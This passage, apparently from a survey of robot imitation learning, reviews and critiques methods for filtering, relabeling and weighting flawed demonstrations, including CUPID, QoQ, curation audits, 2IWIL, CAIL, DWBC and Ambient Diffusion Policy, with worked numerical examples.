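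Agia, Sinha and colleagues (2025), in *CUPID*, apply this to a robot's expected return. Return depends on the physics of the task, which the researchers can't differentiate, so they use a standard device from reinforcement learning and work with the probabilities of the robot's actions instead. If all runs have $T$ steps, the influence of a demonstration $\xi$ is

$$\Psi(\xi) = \mathbb{E}_{\tau}\!\left[\frac{R(\tau)}{T}\sum_{(s',a')\in\tau}\;\sum_{(s,a)\in\xi}\Psi_a\big((s',a'),(s,a)\big)\right].$$

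Let $\tau$ be a trial of the trained policy, and let $R(\tau)$ be +1 if the trial succeeded and −1 if it failed. $\Psi_a$ estimates how much the log-probability of $a'$, the action the robot took in the trial, would rise if the demonstrated pair $(s,a)$ were given extra weight in training. A demonstration therefore scores well if it makes the actions in successful trials more likely and those in failed trials less likely. CUPID ranks the demonstrations by score and removes the lowest $k$, but the user must choose $k$.

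The most striking result comes from a task in which a robot arm had to tuck a recycling bin under a shelf. Two thirds of the demonstrations slid the bin and the rest picked it up first. For the test, the researchers redistributed the weight inside the bin so that sliding no longer worked. The policy trained on all the demonstrations slid the bin every time and never succeeded. Demo-SCORE couldn't run because it had no successful trials to learn from. CUPID traced the failures to the sliding demonstrations, and the policies trained on its selections succeeded 84% to 88% of the time. On another task, pulling a book from a shelf, filtering raised success from 44% to 84%. Both tests used only 25 trials per policy, but differences that large are unlikely to be due to chance.

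The recycling bin example also shows that this kind of score does not reliably indicate what the demonstrator intended. The operators slid the bin on purpose, and sliding worked when they recorded it. CUPID removes demonstrations that lower return in the current trials, whether or not the demonstrator intended the behavior.

How many demonstrations CUPID could usefully remove varied widely across the simulated RoboMimic tasks. About 15% of the demonstrations were enough for lifting a cube, but on the square-peg task, removing almost any hurt performance. Agia and colleagues conclude that all the square-peg demonstrations appear important. Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) point out in *TUCO* that CUPID can also fill the training set with near-duplicates, because it scores demonstrations one at a time. Their method splits each demonstration's influence into its overall effect on return and its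 pattern of effects across individual trials, then favors useful demonstrations whose patterns differ. With half of the square-peg demonstrations removed, this method beat CUPID by 14.2 points and also beat training on the full set. At least some of CUPID's loss on that task therefore seems to come from which demonstrations it kept.

Choosing the right demonstrations can matter much more than having more of them. Zhu and colleagues trained policies for three real-robot tasks, using 10 real demonstrations per task plus simulated ones. The policies' average success rate was 25.8% with all 1,200 simulated demonstrations, and the same with a random 600. It was 73.3% with the 600 that CUPID selected and 85.8% with the 600 that their new method selected.

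### QoQ: influence on trusted demonstrations

CUPID needs a robot to run trials, which can be slow or unsafe with a poor policy. Lee, Min and colleagues (2026), in *Quality over Quantity*, replace the trials with a small validation set of good demonstrations. Their method, QoQ, measures how much each training example should reduce the policy's error on that set. It simplifies the influence function by dropping the inverse matrix and scaling every gradient to length 1:

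$$g(s,a) = \frac{\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a|s)}{\lVert \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a|s)\rVert}, \qquad \text{score}(s,a) = \max_{(s',a')\in D_{\text{val}}} g(s',a')^\top g(s,a).$$

The score is high if learning from $(s,a)$ would change the policy in nearly the same direction as learning from at least one step in the validation set. It is the maximum over validation steps, not the average, because most validation steps are irrelevant to any given training step. For example, a validation step from the grasp is little help in judging a training step from the reach.

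QoQ averages the scores over each run and keeps the highest-scoring runs. Lee and colleagues also tried keeping the best individual steps, but that selected too many grasping steps and too few reaching steps, and the policy did worse.

In simulation, the training set held 100 successful and 100 failed attempts to place a can in the right bin, and the validation set held 10 successes. The policy trained on the data QoQ selected succeeded 99.2% of the time, against 76.0% for the best competing method. On a real robot grasping a banana, the success rates were 86.7% and 56.7%. The reported gains of 23.2 and 30.0 points are relative to other data-selection methods, both of which look for training steps that resemble the validation set.

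These two tests don't show that QoQ beats a plain success filter. Both kept as many runs as there were true successes, a number that can be known only if someone has labeled the outcomes. With those labels, a success filter would have picked exactly the right runs, whereas 83.6% of the steps in QoQ's banana selection came from successful runs. A third test is more informative here, with 80 training runs that moved other objects (a peach, a mango, a snack and gum), none of them labeled failures. Training on the half that QoQ ranked as most useful for a banana gave 93.3% success, well above training on all 80.

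### Simpler scores

*An Efficient Metric for Data Quality Measurement in Imitation Learning* (Sojib, Arthanat and Begum, 2026) compared CUPID with alternatives that need much less computation. The researchers removed half the demonstrations from RoboMimic data sets for two tasks and from data sets of 15 non-experts performing the same tasks. They trained policies on either robot states or images, which made eight comparisons with three training runs each. The average success rate was 58% with no filtering and 53% with CUPID. It was 71% with DemInf, which favors varied demonstrations whose actions are predictable from their states, and 74% with the researchers' own metric. Their metric took 10 seconds per data set, compared with about six hours for CUPID.

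They describe that score as a measure of smoothness. It breaks the gripper's path into frequencies and adds up the power, on the theory that shaky motion adds power at high frequencies. However, the printed formula adds the power at all frequencies, so by Parseval's theorem, shuffling the positions in a run would leave its score unchanged. Under the usual ways of scaling the power, the total grows with the length of the run, so the score may work largely by removing long runs.

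In *Auditing Offline Demonstration Pruning for Online Robot Deployment*, length was also a surprisingly strong signal for choosing which demonstrations to remove. Over 10 paired training runs on RoboMimic's can task, an influence-based score beat random removal by 4.7 points, but ranking demonstrations by length alone did even better. In a separate test on data of mixed quality, 260 of the 270 demonstrations that the length filter removed came from the worst demonstrators.

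Novices take longer because they hesitate and retry, so a demonstration's length partly indicates the demonstrator's skill. Removing long demonstrations is therefore useful for novice data, but it risks discarding good ones when a task requires care or recovery takes time.

Sojib and colleagues also tested their score on demonstrations from five older adults, most in their eighties, who taught a robot to open a microwave. Each person gave 15 to 20 demonstrations. Fine-tuning a general-purpose robot model separately on each person's full set gave an average success rate of 15%. Dropping the 40% of demonstrations with the worst scores raised the average to 38%. All five policies improved, though one rose only from 10% to 15%, or one extra success in 20 trials.

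### Does finding the bad runs fix the policy?

Many filters are designed to detect bad runs, on the assumption that removing them will help. A common measure of detection is AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen good run scores higher than a randomly chosen bad one. It ranges from 0.5 for random scoring to 1 for perfect detection. Three audits from 2026 compare detection with the success of policies trained on the filtered data.

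Bedi (2026), in *Auditing Demonstration Curation Metrics*, tested seven scores on a simple simulated pick-and-place task with 40% bad demonstrations. Every policy trained on 150 demonstrations, so the amount of data couldn't affect the comparison. In one version, the bad demonstrations had shaky motion, detours or early endings. An isolation forest, a standard outlier detector, detected them with an AUROC of 0.97 using only summaries of the actions, and filtering with it recovered nearly all of the lost performance.

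In the other version, the gripper opened while carrying the object. The isolation forest's AUROC fell to 0.54. None of the scores based only on actions clearly helped, and a smoothness score tended to rank the bad runs above the good ones. A nearest-neighbor score that also used the robot's states closed a little under half of the gap to a policy trained on clean data. Bedi notes that the two defects were chosen so that one would show in the actions and the other in the states, so part of this result is by design. The result also applies only to these particular summaries of the actions, since an early release is plainly visible in the gripper commands, which are themselves actions.

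The second audit used LIBERO, a more realistic simulator. In *What Demonstration Curation Metrics Do to Your Policy* (Bedi, 2026), the gripper opened too early in 64 of the 80 runs in the data set. A score based on the timing of the gripper's release had the best AUROC for detecting these runs, 0.804, but training on the data filtered with it gave a policy success rate of only 13.3%. A score that compared each run with the average clean run had an AUROC of 0.638 and gave a success rate of 90.0%. Across the seven scores, AUROC and policy success were essentially uncorrelated.

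The design probably exaggerates this disconnect. Every filter kept 60 runs, but only 16 clean runs existed, so even a perfect detector would have left 44 bad runs in the training set. Some filters still reached 90%, which suggests that the policy was near a threshold where a few more or fewer runs decided the outcome. The results were also unstable. The nearest-neighbor filter averaged 58.9% over three training runs, with a standard deviation of 41.7 points. Comparing runs with the average clean run also requires knowing some clean runs in advance.

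A score can separate failed runs from successful ones just by detecting their length. Five of the scores did this in this data set, where failed runs lasted 500 steps and successful ones about 325. They separated the two groups perfectly, but when Bedi cut every run to 324 steps, their AUROCs fell to between 0.44 and 0.76.

The third audit, *Phase-Localized Curation Does Not Help* (Bedi, 2026), tested a filter that scores each phase of the task separately, which might help if the error occurs in one phase, such as the lift. The filter uses whichever score works best for each phase, then averages the ranks. On three LIBERO tasks, with five training runs per condition, it was never the best of the three strategies tested. The others were a global filter, which gives the whole demonstration a single score, and a uniform filter, which uses the same score in every phase. On the first task, the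 phase-by-phase filter gave 86.0%, against 92.0% for the global filter and 91.3% for the uniform one. In the same order, the figures were 78.0%, 58.0% and 83.3% on the second task, and 22.7%, 30.7% and 48.0% on the third.

Bedi attributes the failure to dilution. For example, if a clean run ranks at 0.9 in the lift but 0.3 in each of the other three phases, and a bad run ranks at 0.1 in the lift and 0.6 elsewhere, the bad run has the higher average, 0.475 to 0.45. This explanation is plausible, but the data are too noisy to show that the phase-by-phase filter is harmful. On the second task, the filter's five policies succeeded 90%, 0%, 100%, 100% and 100% of the time. Without the second training run, the phase-by-phase filter would average 97.5% and the uniform filter 80%.

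Across the three audits, the best filter in each test gave these success rates:

| Test | Bad runs | Training runs | No filtering | Best filter | Clean data only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple simulator, shaky or shortened runs | 40% | 3 | 55.3% | 71.3% | 72.0% |
| Simple simulator, early release | 40% | 3 | 36.0% | 48.0% | 62.7% |
| LIBERO, second audit | 80% | 3 | 3.3% | 91.1% | 93.3% |
| LIBERO, third audit, task 1 | 80% | 5 | 10.7% | 92.0% | 93.3% |
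| LIBERO, third audit, task 2 | 80% | 5 | 64.0% | 83.3% | 90.7% |
| LIBERO, third audit, task 3 | 80% | 5 | 13.3% | 48.0% | 97.3% |

These figures somewhat overstate the benefit of filtering because they are for whichever filter performed best. Someone with real data would have to choose a filter before seeing the results. On the second task of the third audit, the global filter gave a lower average than no filtering.

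### Relabeling instead of removing

Sometimes the movement in a run is fine and only its description is wrong. A robot might pick up a bottle in a run labeled "place the bottle in the box." *Auditing Instruction—Trajectory Mismatches in Multimodal Robot Demonstrations* (Holk, Takanami and colleagues, 2026) compared removing such runs with correcting them.

The method converts each run's camera images and robot states into lists of features. It then estimates the run's correct instruction from the labels of the 30 most similar runs and from how close the run is to the average run for each instruction. It gives more weight to camera views and robot states that indicate an instruction more clearly. If the estimate disagrees with the recorded instruction, the method flags the run and proposes a new label.

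For a test on a real robot, the researchers paired 30% of 1,260 demonstrations with wrong instructions. The robot made 20 attempts at each of four tasks: focusing on, driving to, picking up and placing an object.

| Training data | Focus | Drive | Pick up | Place | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 95% | 85% | 65% | 50% | 73.8% |
| Flagged runs removed | 100% | 100% | 75% | 40% | 78.8% |
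| Flagged runs relabeled | 100% | 100% | 95% | 65% | 90.0% |

Holk and colleagues attribute the drop in placement to lost coverage, because removing a run with a wrong instruction also removes its correct movements. The robot can apparently learn to focus and drive from fewer examples once the instructions are clean, but placing an object takes finer control and so requires more examples. Relabeling the run instead corrects its instruction and keeps its movements.

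The explanation makes sense, but the placement figures alone are weak evidence for it. The drop from 50% to 40% is a difference of two attempts out of 20. The pattern reversed when the researchers used a rival method to flag the runs, with placement at 60% after removal and 40% after relabeling. The overall advantage of relabeling is better supported. Relabeling raised successes from 59 to 72 out of 80, while removal raised them to 63.

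Relabeling requires a correct label to assign. Here the robot had a short list of possible instructions and plenty of runs showing each one. A misclick is harder to fix because somebody has to work out which action the operator meant.

### Choosing a cutoff

Good and bad runs nearly always overlap in score, so any cutoff will discard some good runs and keep some bad ones. In a hypothetical set of 1,000 runs of the block task, the operator does well in 660 under ordinary conditions and in 40 with the block in an awkward corner. The other 300 runs are bad. Scores in each group are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.1, and the means are 0.7 for the ordinary good runs, 0.6 for the awkward ones and 0.5 for the bad ones. The awkward runs score lower than the ordinary good ones because they are slower and less smooth. This score has an AUROC of about 0.91, better than most of those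 in the audits.

| Keep runs above | Good, ordinary | Good, awkward corner | Bad | Bad share of data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No cutoff | 660 | 40 | 300 | 30% |
| 0.5 | 645 | 34 | 150 | 18% |
| 0.6 | 555 | 20 | 48 | 8% |
| 0.7 | 330 | 6 | 7 | 2% |

A cutoff of 0.5 is a good tradeoff because it removes 150 bad runs and only 21 good ones. Raising it to 0.6 removes about one more good run for each additional bad one. Raising it again to 0.7 removes another 239 good runs but just 41 bad ones, and leaves only six examples of the awkward corner.

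The scores alone can't settle the choice between 0.5 and 0.6, because that depends on how much harm a bad run does compared with the good that another sound run adds. If the bad runs all drop the block at the same point in the lift, removing them is probably worth a lot of good data. If they fail in scattered ways, it may not be. The practical answer is to train policies at several cutoffs, repeat each a few times, and test them with the block in the awkward corner as well as in easy positions. Lee and colleagues likewise recommend trying several sizes. Another option is to rank the awkward runs only against each other, so that the filter doesn't mistake difficulty for poor quality. (Giving low-scoring runs less weight avoids a hard cutoff altogether.)

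The best share of demonstrations to keep varies between tasks, even with the same ranking method. Zhu and colleagues used CUPID's ranking to choose demonstrations from one simulator for policies that ran in another. On a peg task, success was 53.8% when they kept 5% of the demonstrations, 70.9% at 50% and 67.4% at 75%. On a cupcake task, keeping 25% gave the best result.

The clearest sign of over-filtering is a policy that does worse than one trained on all the demonstrations, or on those left after removing the same number at random. Over-filtering can happen even when the average quality of the data rises. When Sojib and colleagues removed the half of RoboMimic's square-peg demonstrations with the lowest quality labels, the average label rose from about 2 to 2.67 out of 3, but the success rate of policies trained on robot states fell from 87% to 85%.

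Other signs are easy to miss in an overall success rate. The policy may start to fail in one region of the table or at one stage of the task, or its results may begin to vary widely between training runs. Comparing the data before and after filtering can also help, and it requires no training. In the example, awkward-corner runs fall from 5.7% of the good data to 1.9% after a cutoff of 0.7. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that Demo-SCORE can narrow the range of states a policy handles, and recommend it for the final stage of training, after the policy has learned from broader data.

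Demonstrations held back for testing should be sampled from the original data, before filtering. If the same filter is applied to them, they will contain few difficult situations, and a policy that can no longer handle those situations will still appear to do well.

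## Weighting demonstrations by confidence

A filter gives every demonstration a weight of 1 or 0, so it discards a run that falls just below the cutoff. Weighting also allows values in between, which lets a doubtful step contribute a little. Most weighting methods rely on confidence scores, which can differ from step to step, so a mistake can lose influence while the rest of the run keeps its weight.

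### The reweighting identity

Wu and colleagues, who in 2019 described imperfect data as a mixture of optimal and non-optimal behavior, also showed how to recover the optimal part. Let $x$ stand for a state-action pair, and let $y=+1$ mean that an optimal policy produced it. Then $\alpha = \Pr(y=+1)$ is the optimal share of the data, $r(x) = \Pr(y=+1 \mid x)$ is the confidence score, and Bayes' rule gives

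$$p_{\text{opt}}(x) = \Pr(x \mid y=+1) = \frac{\Pr(y=+1 \mid x)\,p(x)}{\Pr(y=+1)} = \frac{r(x)\,p(x)}{\alpha}.$$

Weighting each recorded pair by $r(x)/\alpha$ turns any average over the recorded data into an average over optimal behavior. With $\alpha = 1/3$, a pair with confidence 0.9 gets a weight of 2.7, and one with confidence 0.1 gets 0.3.

Suppose a data set has 240 pairs, 70 with a score of 0.9 and 170 with a score of 0.1. The mean score is $(63+17)/240 = 1/3$. In practice, one would also use this mean to estimate $\alpha$. The high-scoring pairs make up 29% of the data before weighting and $70 \times 2.7/240$, or 79%, afterward.

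One in ten of those high-scoring pairs came from a bad policy, and these also get a weight of 2.7. This does no harm, because they show the same actions in the same states as the pairs from good policies, as when a bad operator performs a reach competently.

The identity also corrects the earlier example of a gripper jammed against the table, where 90% of all the data was good but only 31% of the data in that state was. The weight for that state is $0.31/0.9 = 0.345$. Multiplying it by the state's share of the data, 0.0029, gives 0.001, which is how often the good operators visited the state.

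For behavior cloning, only the relative weights matter, since multiplying all of them by a constant leaves the best policy unchanged. In the example with 98 commands of 1 mm forward and two slips of 20 mm backward, the clone's output was 0.58 mm. Scoring the good commands 0.95 and the slips 0.1 raises it to

$$\frac{98(0.95)(1) - 2(0.1)(20)}{98(0.95) + 2(0.1)} \approx 0.95 \text{ mm}.$$

Weighting can't supply missing behavior, though. If nobody recorded the right action in some state, $p(x)$ is zero there and stays zero under any weight.

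### Scoring a fifth of the data

Someone has to provide the scores. Wu and colleagues argue that judging behavior is easier than performing it well. For example, a basketball fan can spot a bad pass without being able to play. Scoring every pair would still be slow, so their two methods need scores for only some of them.

Both methods extend generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), in which the policy practices the task as it learns. A classifier $D$, called the discriminator, estimates the probability that a pair came from the policy and not from the demonstrations. The policy receives a reward of $-\log D(x)$, so it earns more for pairs that resemble the demonstrations. The two train in alternation on the objective

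$$\min_\theta \max_D\; \mathbb{E}_{x\sim p_\theta}[\log D(x)] + \mathbb{E}_{x\sim p_{\text{opt}}}[\log(1-D(x))],$$

where $p_\theta$ is the policy's normalized occupancy measure. At the ideal solution the two distributions match and the discriminator can only guess. If the demonstrations are flawed, ordinary GAIL matches the flaws as well.

The first method, 2IWIL (two-step importance weighting imitation learning), begins by training a classifier $g$ to predict the missing scores. With scored data alone, the natural loss is $r\,\ell(g) + (1-r)\,\ell(-g)$, which treats a pair scored 0.7 as 70% of a good example and 30% of a bad one. Wu and colleagues rearrange this loss so that unscored pairs can supply part of it:

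$$R(g) = \mathbb{E}_{\text{scored}}\big[r(\ell(g)-\ell(-g)) + (1-\beta)\,\ell(-g)\big] + \beta\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{unscored}}\big[\ell(-g)\big].$$

The estimate has the same expected value for any $\beta$ between 0 and 1, because scored and unscored pairs follow the same distribution. The unscored pairs mainly reduce its random error. Minimizing the loss $\ell$ must give true probabilities, as it does with the logistic loss. In the second step, 2IWIL runs GAIL and weights each demonstrated pair by $r/\alpha$.

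Any mistakes in the predicted scores carry over into the second step. IC-GAIL (GAIL with imperfect demonstration and confidence) avoids this by not predicting scores at all. It leaves the demonstrations as they are and dilutes the policy's own behavior with bad data until the two mixtures match:

$$p = (1-\alpha)\,p_{\text{non}} + \alpha\,p_\theta.$$

The demonstrations $p$ contain the same bad data in the same proportion, so the bad parts cancel and $p_\theta$ must equal $p_{\text{opt}}$. There is no separate sample of bad behavior, but weighting each scored pair by $(1-r)/(1-\alpha)$ provides one. This weight comes from applying the same identity to the other part of the mixture.

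If $\alpha$ is small, the policy makes up little of the mixture and learns slowly. Wu and colleagues therefore replaced $\alpha$ with 0.7 on the policy's side in all their experiments, although the real share was about 1/3. They acknowledge that this biases the objective. Solving $0.7\,p_\theta + 0.3\,p_{\text{non}} = \tfrac13 p_{\text{opt}} + \tfrac23 p_{\text{non}}$ gives a $p_\theta$ that is only 48% optimal. The guarantee therefore doesn't cover the version they tested, and something else must explain its good results.

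The tests used five simulated walking, running and swimming tasks in MuJoCo, a physics simulator, with five random seeds each. An optimal policy and two half-trained ones supplied equal numbers of pairs. The total ranged from 20 pairs for the Hopper task to 2,500 for HalfCheetah. Instead of human labelers, a classifier trained on the demonstrations scored a random 20% of the pairs.

Both methods beat ordinary GAIL on the full mixture by a wide margin, and IC-GAIL came close to the optimal policy's return on four of the five tasks. 2IWIL learned faster, which matters when practice is limited. The most direct test of the identity used only the scored pairs, and weighted GAIL beat unweighted GAIL on every task. The gains were smaller on Walker2d, possibly because the scores carried too little information. The researchers also added Gaussian noise to the scores on one task, Ant, and both methods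 still performed well.

These results provide little evidence about human slips. A half-trained policy behaves badly much of the time and reaches states that the optimal policy rarely visits, so a classifier can often recognize its data from the state alone. An operator's misclick happens during otherwise good work, in a state that good operators visit constantly, so a classifier can recognize it only from the action. The simulated labeler also had the unusual advantage of learning from data in which the source of each pair was known.

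### Learning the scores from a ranking

*Confidence-Aware Imitation Learning from Demonstrations with Varying Optimality* (Zhang, Cao and colleagues, 2021) presents CAIL, a method that does not use human scores. CAIL learns a confidence value for every state-action pair and adjusts it according to how well the resulting model performs.

This takes two losses. The *inner loss* is the ordinary imitation loss, with each pair weighted by its current confidence $\beta_i$. The *outer loss* measures the quality of the learned model on separate evidence. In each round, CAIL takes a trial step on the inner loss, from parameters $\theta$ to $\theta'$, and checks the outer loss at $\theta'$. It then changes the confidences in the direction that would have lowered the outer loss, returns to $\theta$ and takes the real step with the new confidences. If $\ell_i$ is the loss on pair $i$ and $\mu$ is the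 step size, the chain rule gives

$$\frac{\partial L_{\text{out}}}{\partial \beta_i} = -\mu\,\nabla L_{\text{out}}(\theta')^\top \nabla \ell_i(\theta).$$

CAIL raises a pair's confidence if learning from it moves the model in a direction that also improves the outer loss, and it keeps updating a weight for every step during training. QoQ's filter uses a similar product of gradients to rank whole runs instead.

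The outer loss needs a measure of quality, for which Zhang and colleagues used a ranking of 5% of the trajectories, or 10 out of 200. Their inner method, adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL), is a relative of GAIL whose discriminator contains a reward function. CAIL adds up that reward over each ranked trajectory and penalizes any pair whose totals contradict the ranking. In principle, another measure of success could replace the ranking, as long as it has a usable gradient. The researchers prove that the outer loss never rises if the inner and outer gradients point in roughly the same direction, but whether they do is much of what a user would want to know.

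The table shows average returns, where higher is better. The simulated and real arms had to carry a bottle around an obstacle and set it on a platform.

| Method | Reacher | Ant | Simulated arm | Real arm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIRL, no weights | −25.9 | 3,016 | −237.0 | −597.8 |
| 2IWIL | −23.1 | 3,474 | −120.6 | −52.4 |
| CAIL | −7.8 | 3,826 | −62.9 | −34.3 |
| Oracle | −4.3 | 4,787 | −35.4 | −31.1 |

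CAIL performed best in every environment, though its advantage over 2IWIL on Ant (p = 0.14) and the simulated arm (p = 0.10) could be due to chance. On the simulated arm, both methods succeeded in all 100 trials, and 2IWIL earned a lower return only because it took longer detours. CAIL also did best on Ant after the researchers removed every optimal demonstration, so it doesn't need any optimal demonstrations. The flawed demonstrations again came from partially trained policies or, for the arms, from hand-designed paths that took detours or hit the obstacle.

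Scores can also come from another environment. Cao, Wang and Sadigh (2022), in *Learning from Imperfect Demonstrations via Adversarial Confidence Transfer*, start with scored demonstrations from, say, a simulated arm and unscored ones from a real arm. They train a network to map both to common features, so that a score predictor trained in simulation also works on the real data. The features have to match over short sequences as well as single steps, because the order of the steps helps identify them. The method only works if states and actions in one environment have counterparts in the other.

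### Weights from a small trusted set

*Discriminator-Weighted Offline Imitation Learning from Suboptimal Demonstrations* (Xu, Zhan and colleagues, 2022) derives weights from a few trusted demonstrations, so a team doesn't need scores or rankings. Its method, discriminator-weighted behavior cloning (DWBC), learns entirely from recordings, without running the policy during training.

The obvious approach is to train a discriminator $d$ to output 1 for trusted pairs and 0 for pairs from the large mixed set. But the mixed set contains good pairs too, and the discriminator would learn to reject them. DWBC instead treats the mixed pairs as unlabeled and minimizes

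$$\eta\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{trusted}}[-\log d] + \mathbb{E}_{\text{mixed}}[-\log(1-d)] - \eta\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{trusted}}[-\log(1-d)].$$

Here $\eta$ is the assumed share of good pairs in the mixed set, which the user has to choose. The last term subtracts the penalty that those good pairs would otherwise add to the middle term. If the discriminator sees only the state and action, the minimum is at

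$$d(x) = \frac{\eta\,p_{\text{trusted}}(x)}{p_{\text{mixed}}(x)},$$

which is the confidence score $r(x)$ again, with $\eta$ in place of $\alpha$. A correct value of $\eta$ and enough trusted data would therefore give the same scores that Wu and colleagues wanted from people.

DWBC differs in that its discriminator also receives the log-probability that the current policy gives to the recorded action. Xu and colleagues give the example of a trusted set that covers only the ends of good runs. The starts of good runs in the mixed set then look nothing like the trusted pairs, but the policy's prediction may help separate them from bad ones. The policy and the discriminator train together, and each mixed pair gets a cloning weight of $1/(1-d)$. The method limits $d$ to between 0.1 and 0.9, so the weights range from 1.1 to 10.

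A bad pair therefore keeps at least a ninth of a good pair's weight. In one test, the mixed set held nine expert runs and 1,000 random ones, and the trusted set held a single expert run. Counting by runs, the random data in the mixed set would outweigh the expert data by 12 to 1 even if the discriminator separated them perfectly. The method still worked, presumably because random runs mostly visit states that expert runs don't. A flexible policy can learn bad actions there without changing what it does in the states that matter, but slips happen in those same states.

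On the Hopper version of that test, DWBC scored 86.7 on a scale where a random policy gets 0 and an expert 100. Cloning only the trusted run scored 24.2, and cloning everything scored 2.3. Xu and colleagues count DWBC as the best method on 27 of 36 data sets. It led on 21 of the 24 that combined expert runs with random or badly cloned ones, but on only about half of the 12 whose runs covered many levels of skill. It could also do worse than cloning the trusted runs alone. On one door-opening set, DWBC scored 5.2 and cloning the trusted runs scored 31.0, although the 31.0 varied a lot between seeds.

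Later work mostly tries to make the discriminator's output more reliable. *Theoretical Analysis of Offline Imitation With Supplementary Dataset* (2023) points out that DWBC's discriminator is not guaranteed to estimate the ratio of the two distributions, because it takes the policy's log-probability as an extra input. Its alternative, WBCU, trains a plain classifier on states and actions and weights each state-action pair by the estimated ratio. WBCU did well on both noisy expert data and a learning agent's full history, while DWBC did well on only one of them.

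Yoon and Seo (2026), in *How to Mitigate the Distribution Shift Problem in Robotics Control*, warn that a discriminator becomes biased when the trusted set is tiny compared with the mixed one, as it usually is. They fit a separate model to each set and train the discriminator to stay close to the ratio that these models predict. With a million mixed samples and few trusted ones, this discriminator converged faster and separated the two sets better. A second discriminator can use data known to be bad. *Learning What to Do and What Not To Do* (2025) adds one to DWBC and bases each weight on the "good" discriminator's output minus the "bad" one's.

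### Limiting poor data to part of the diffusion process

All of these methods give each pair one weight for everything it could teach. But a shaky demonstration may show the right route and the wrong hand movement. *Ambient Diffusion Policy* (Wei, Pfaff and colleagues, 2026) introduces a way to learn the route without the hand movement in diffusion policies, which are now common in robotics.

A diffusion policy generates a short sequence of actions by starting from random noise and removing it in stages. In training, the method adds noise of strength $\sigma_t$ to a recorded sequence $A_0$, and a network learns to recover the original from the noisy version

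$$A_t = A_0 + \sigma_t Z, \qquad Z \sim \mathcal{N}(0, I).$$

Robot movements have most of their energy in slow, large motions, which remain visible under heavy noise, while small, quick ones disappear first. The network therefore learns the overall plan at high noise levels, such as which way to go around an obstacle, and learns details at low noise levels, such as smoothness and the exact grasp.

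Suppose a careful operator moves 1 mm further than a shaky one at some step. Under noise with a standard deviation of 5 mm, the best possible classifier could tell the two commands apart only 54% of the time. If the operators had passed an obstacle on opposite sides, 20 cm apart, it could tell them apart almost every time. So at this noise level, the shaky run is safe to learn from as long as its route is right.

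Ambient Diffusion Policy changes only which examples the network trains on at each noise level. It uses trusted data at every level, and poor data only above an upper threshold $t_{\min}$, below a lower threshold $t_{\max}$, or both. To set $t_{\min}$, the researchers either try several values or train a classifier to separate noisy trusted actions from noisy poor ones, then take the lowest noise level at which the classifier fails. The range above $t_{\min}$ is for data with a good plan but poor small movements, and the range below $t_{\max}$ is for data with good small movements but the wrong plan. At low noise, the network fills in each action mostly from its neighbors in the sequence, so it can learn a grasp without learning where the object should go.

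In a maze test, the trusted set had 50 smooth paths and the poor set had 5,000 jittery ones. The table compares the method with filtering, which uses only the trusted data, and with co-training, which mixes in the poor data at the best constant weight the researchers found. In the second test, a robot had to sort blocks into two bins. The trusted set had 50 correct demonstrations, and the poor set had 200 that put every block in the wrong bin.

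| | Filtering | Co-training | Ambient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maze: success | 57.5% | 99.4% | 99.5% |
| Maze: roughness of path | 31.9 | 62.2 | 31.0 |
| Sorting: blocks placed in any bin | 61.9% | 87.2% | 95.0% |
| Sorting: placed blocks in the correct bin | 98.6% | 26.0% | 98.2% |
| Sorting: success | 61.0% | 22.7% | 93.3% |

The sorting result is striking because every run in the poor set failed at the task. With a constant weight, a policy can't learn to grasp from those runs without also learning where they put the blocks. Wei and colleagues also trained a policy on only the wrong-bin data at low noise and only the correct data at high noise. It put 97.9% of the blocks it placed in the correct bin, which is good evidence that grasping and choosing a bin separate by noise level.

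In the real-robot experiments, the poor data came from Open X-Embodiment, a large public collection of robot recordings. With 50 trusted demonstrations of clearing a table, filtering achieved 68.2% task completion. Co-training added 2 to 3 points, and Ambient Diffusion Policy beat co-training by up to 12%. In a second task, its block towers were on average up to 33% taller than those from co-training. Each policy had only 20 trials. Ambient Diffusion Policy was also less sensitive to the weight given to each data source, while the co-trained policies were too dangerous to run on the robot without careful weighting.

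In *Imperfection for Precision*, Wei, Liu and colleagues (2026) independently developed much the same idea for tasks with tolerances of a fraction of a millimeter. They use imprecise demonstrations of the right task at high noise and precise demonstrations of a different task at low noise. A robot trained on 100 precise demonstrations plugged in a cable in 78.3% of 60 trials, and mixing in 50 imprecise ones in the ordinary way reduced that to 25.0%. Restricting each source to its own noise range raised success by up to 31.7 points across the tasks.

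Ambient Diffusion Policy doesn't need a description of what is wrong with the poor data, but someone must separate that data from the trusted recordings. For the high-precision method, someone must also sort the poor data into imprecise and wrong-task recordings, because each kind has its own rule for setting the noise range. Ambient Diffusion Policy doesn't yet handle recordings whose images differ from what the robot will see, so a frozen camera would remain a problem. It may also be poorly suited to scattered slips, such as a gripper opening in mid-lift, because noise strong enough to hide such a large, sudden change may also hide much of the plan. Wei and colleagues can set the threshold separately for each data point, which raised success from 87.0% to 93.5% in a task of pushing an object into place, but none of their main tests used human slips.

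### How weighting fails

Scores are *calibrated* if, among all the pairs with a score of 0.7, 70% came from good behavior. The reweighting identity needs calibrated scores, not just a correct ranking. Suppose an underconfident labeler scores the 240 pairs from the first example 0.6 and 0.4 instead of 0.9 and 0.1. The order is the same, so the AUROC doesn't change, but the high-scoring pairs now make up only $42/110$, or 38%, of the weighted data instead of 79%. Without weighting, they make up 29%.

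To run 2IWIL without real confidence scores in the CAIL experiments, Zhang and colleagues ranked some trajectories and spaced their scores evenly from 0 to 1. On Reacher, 2IWIL's return was −23.3 with 5% of the trajectories labeled and −25.2 with all of them. The extra labels didn't help, probably because they were derived from rankings and were not real confidence scores. CAIL, which needs only the order, scored −8.0 with just two ranked trajectories. The 2IWIL result is a reason to check a scorer on some pairs of known origin before using its output as weights.

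Confident errors are worse. Suppose 10 of the 170 low-scoring pairs are botched grasps that look fine on video, and the labeler scores them 0.9. These pairs are 4.2% of the data. Correct scores would reduce their share of the total weight to 1.3%, but the labeler's scores raise it to 10.2%, which is worse than using no weights. The noise test on Ant doesn't address this problem, because independent errors in the scores partly cancel out, while a labeler's consistent errors don't. If a labeler shares the operator's mistaken belief about where the block is, every off-center grasp may get a high score.

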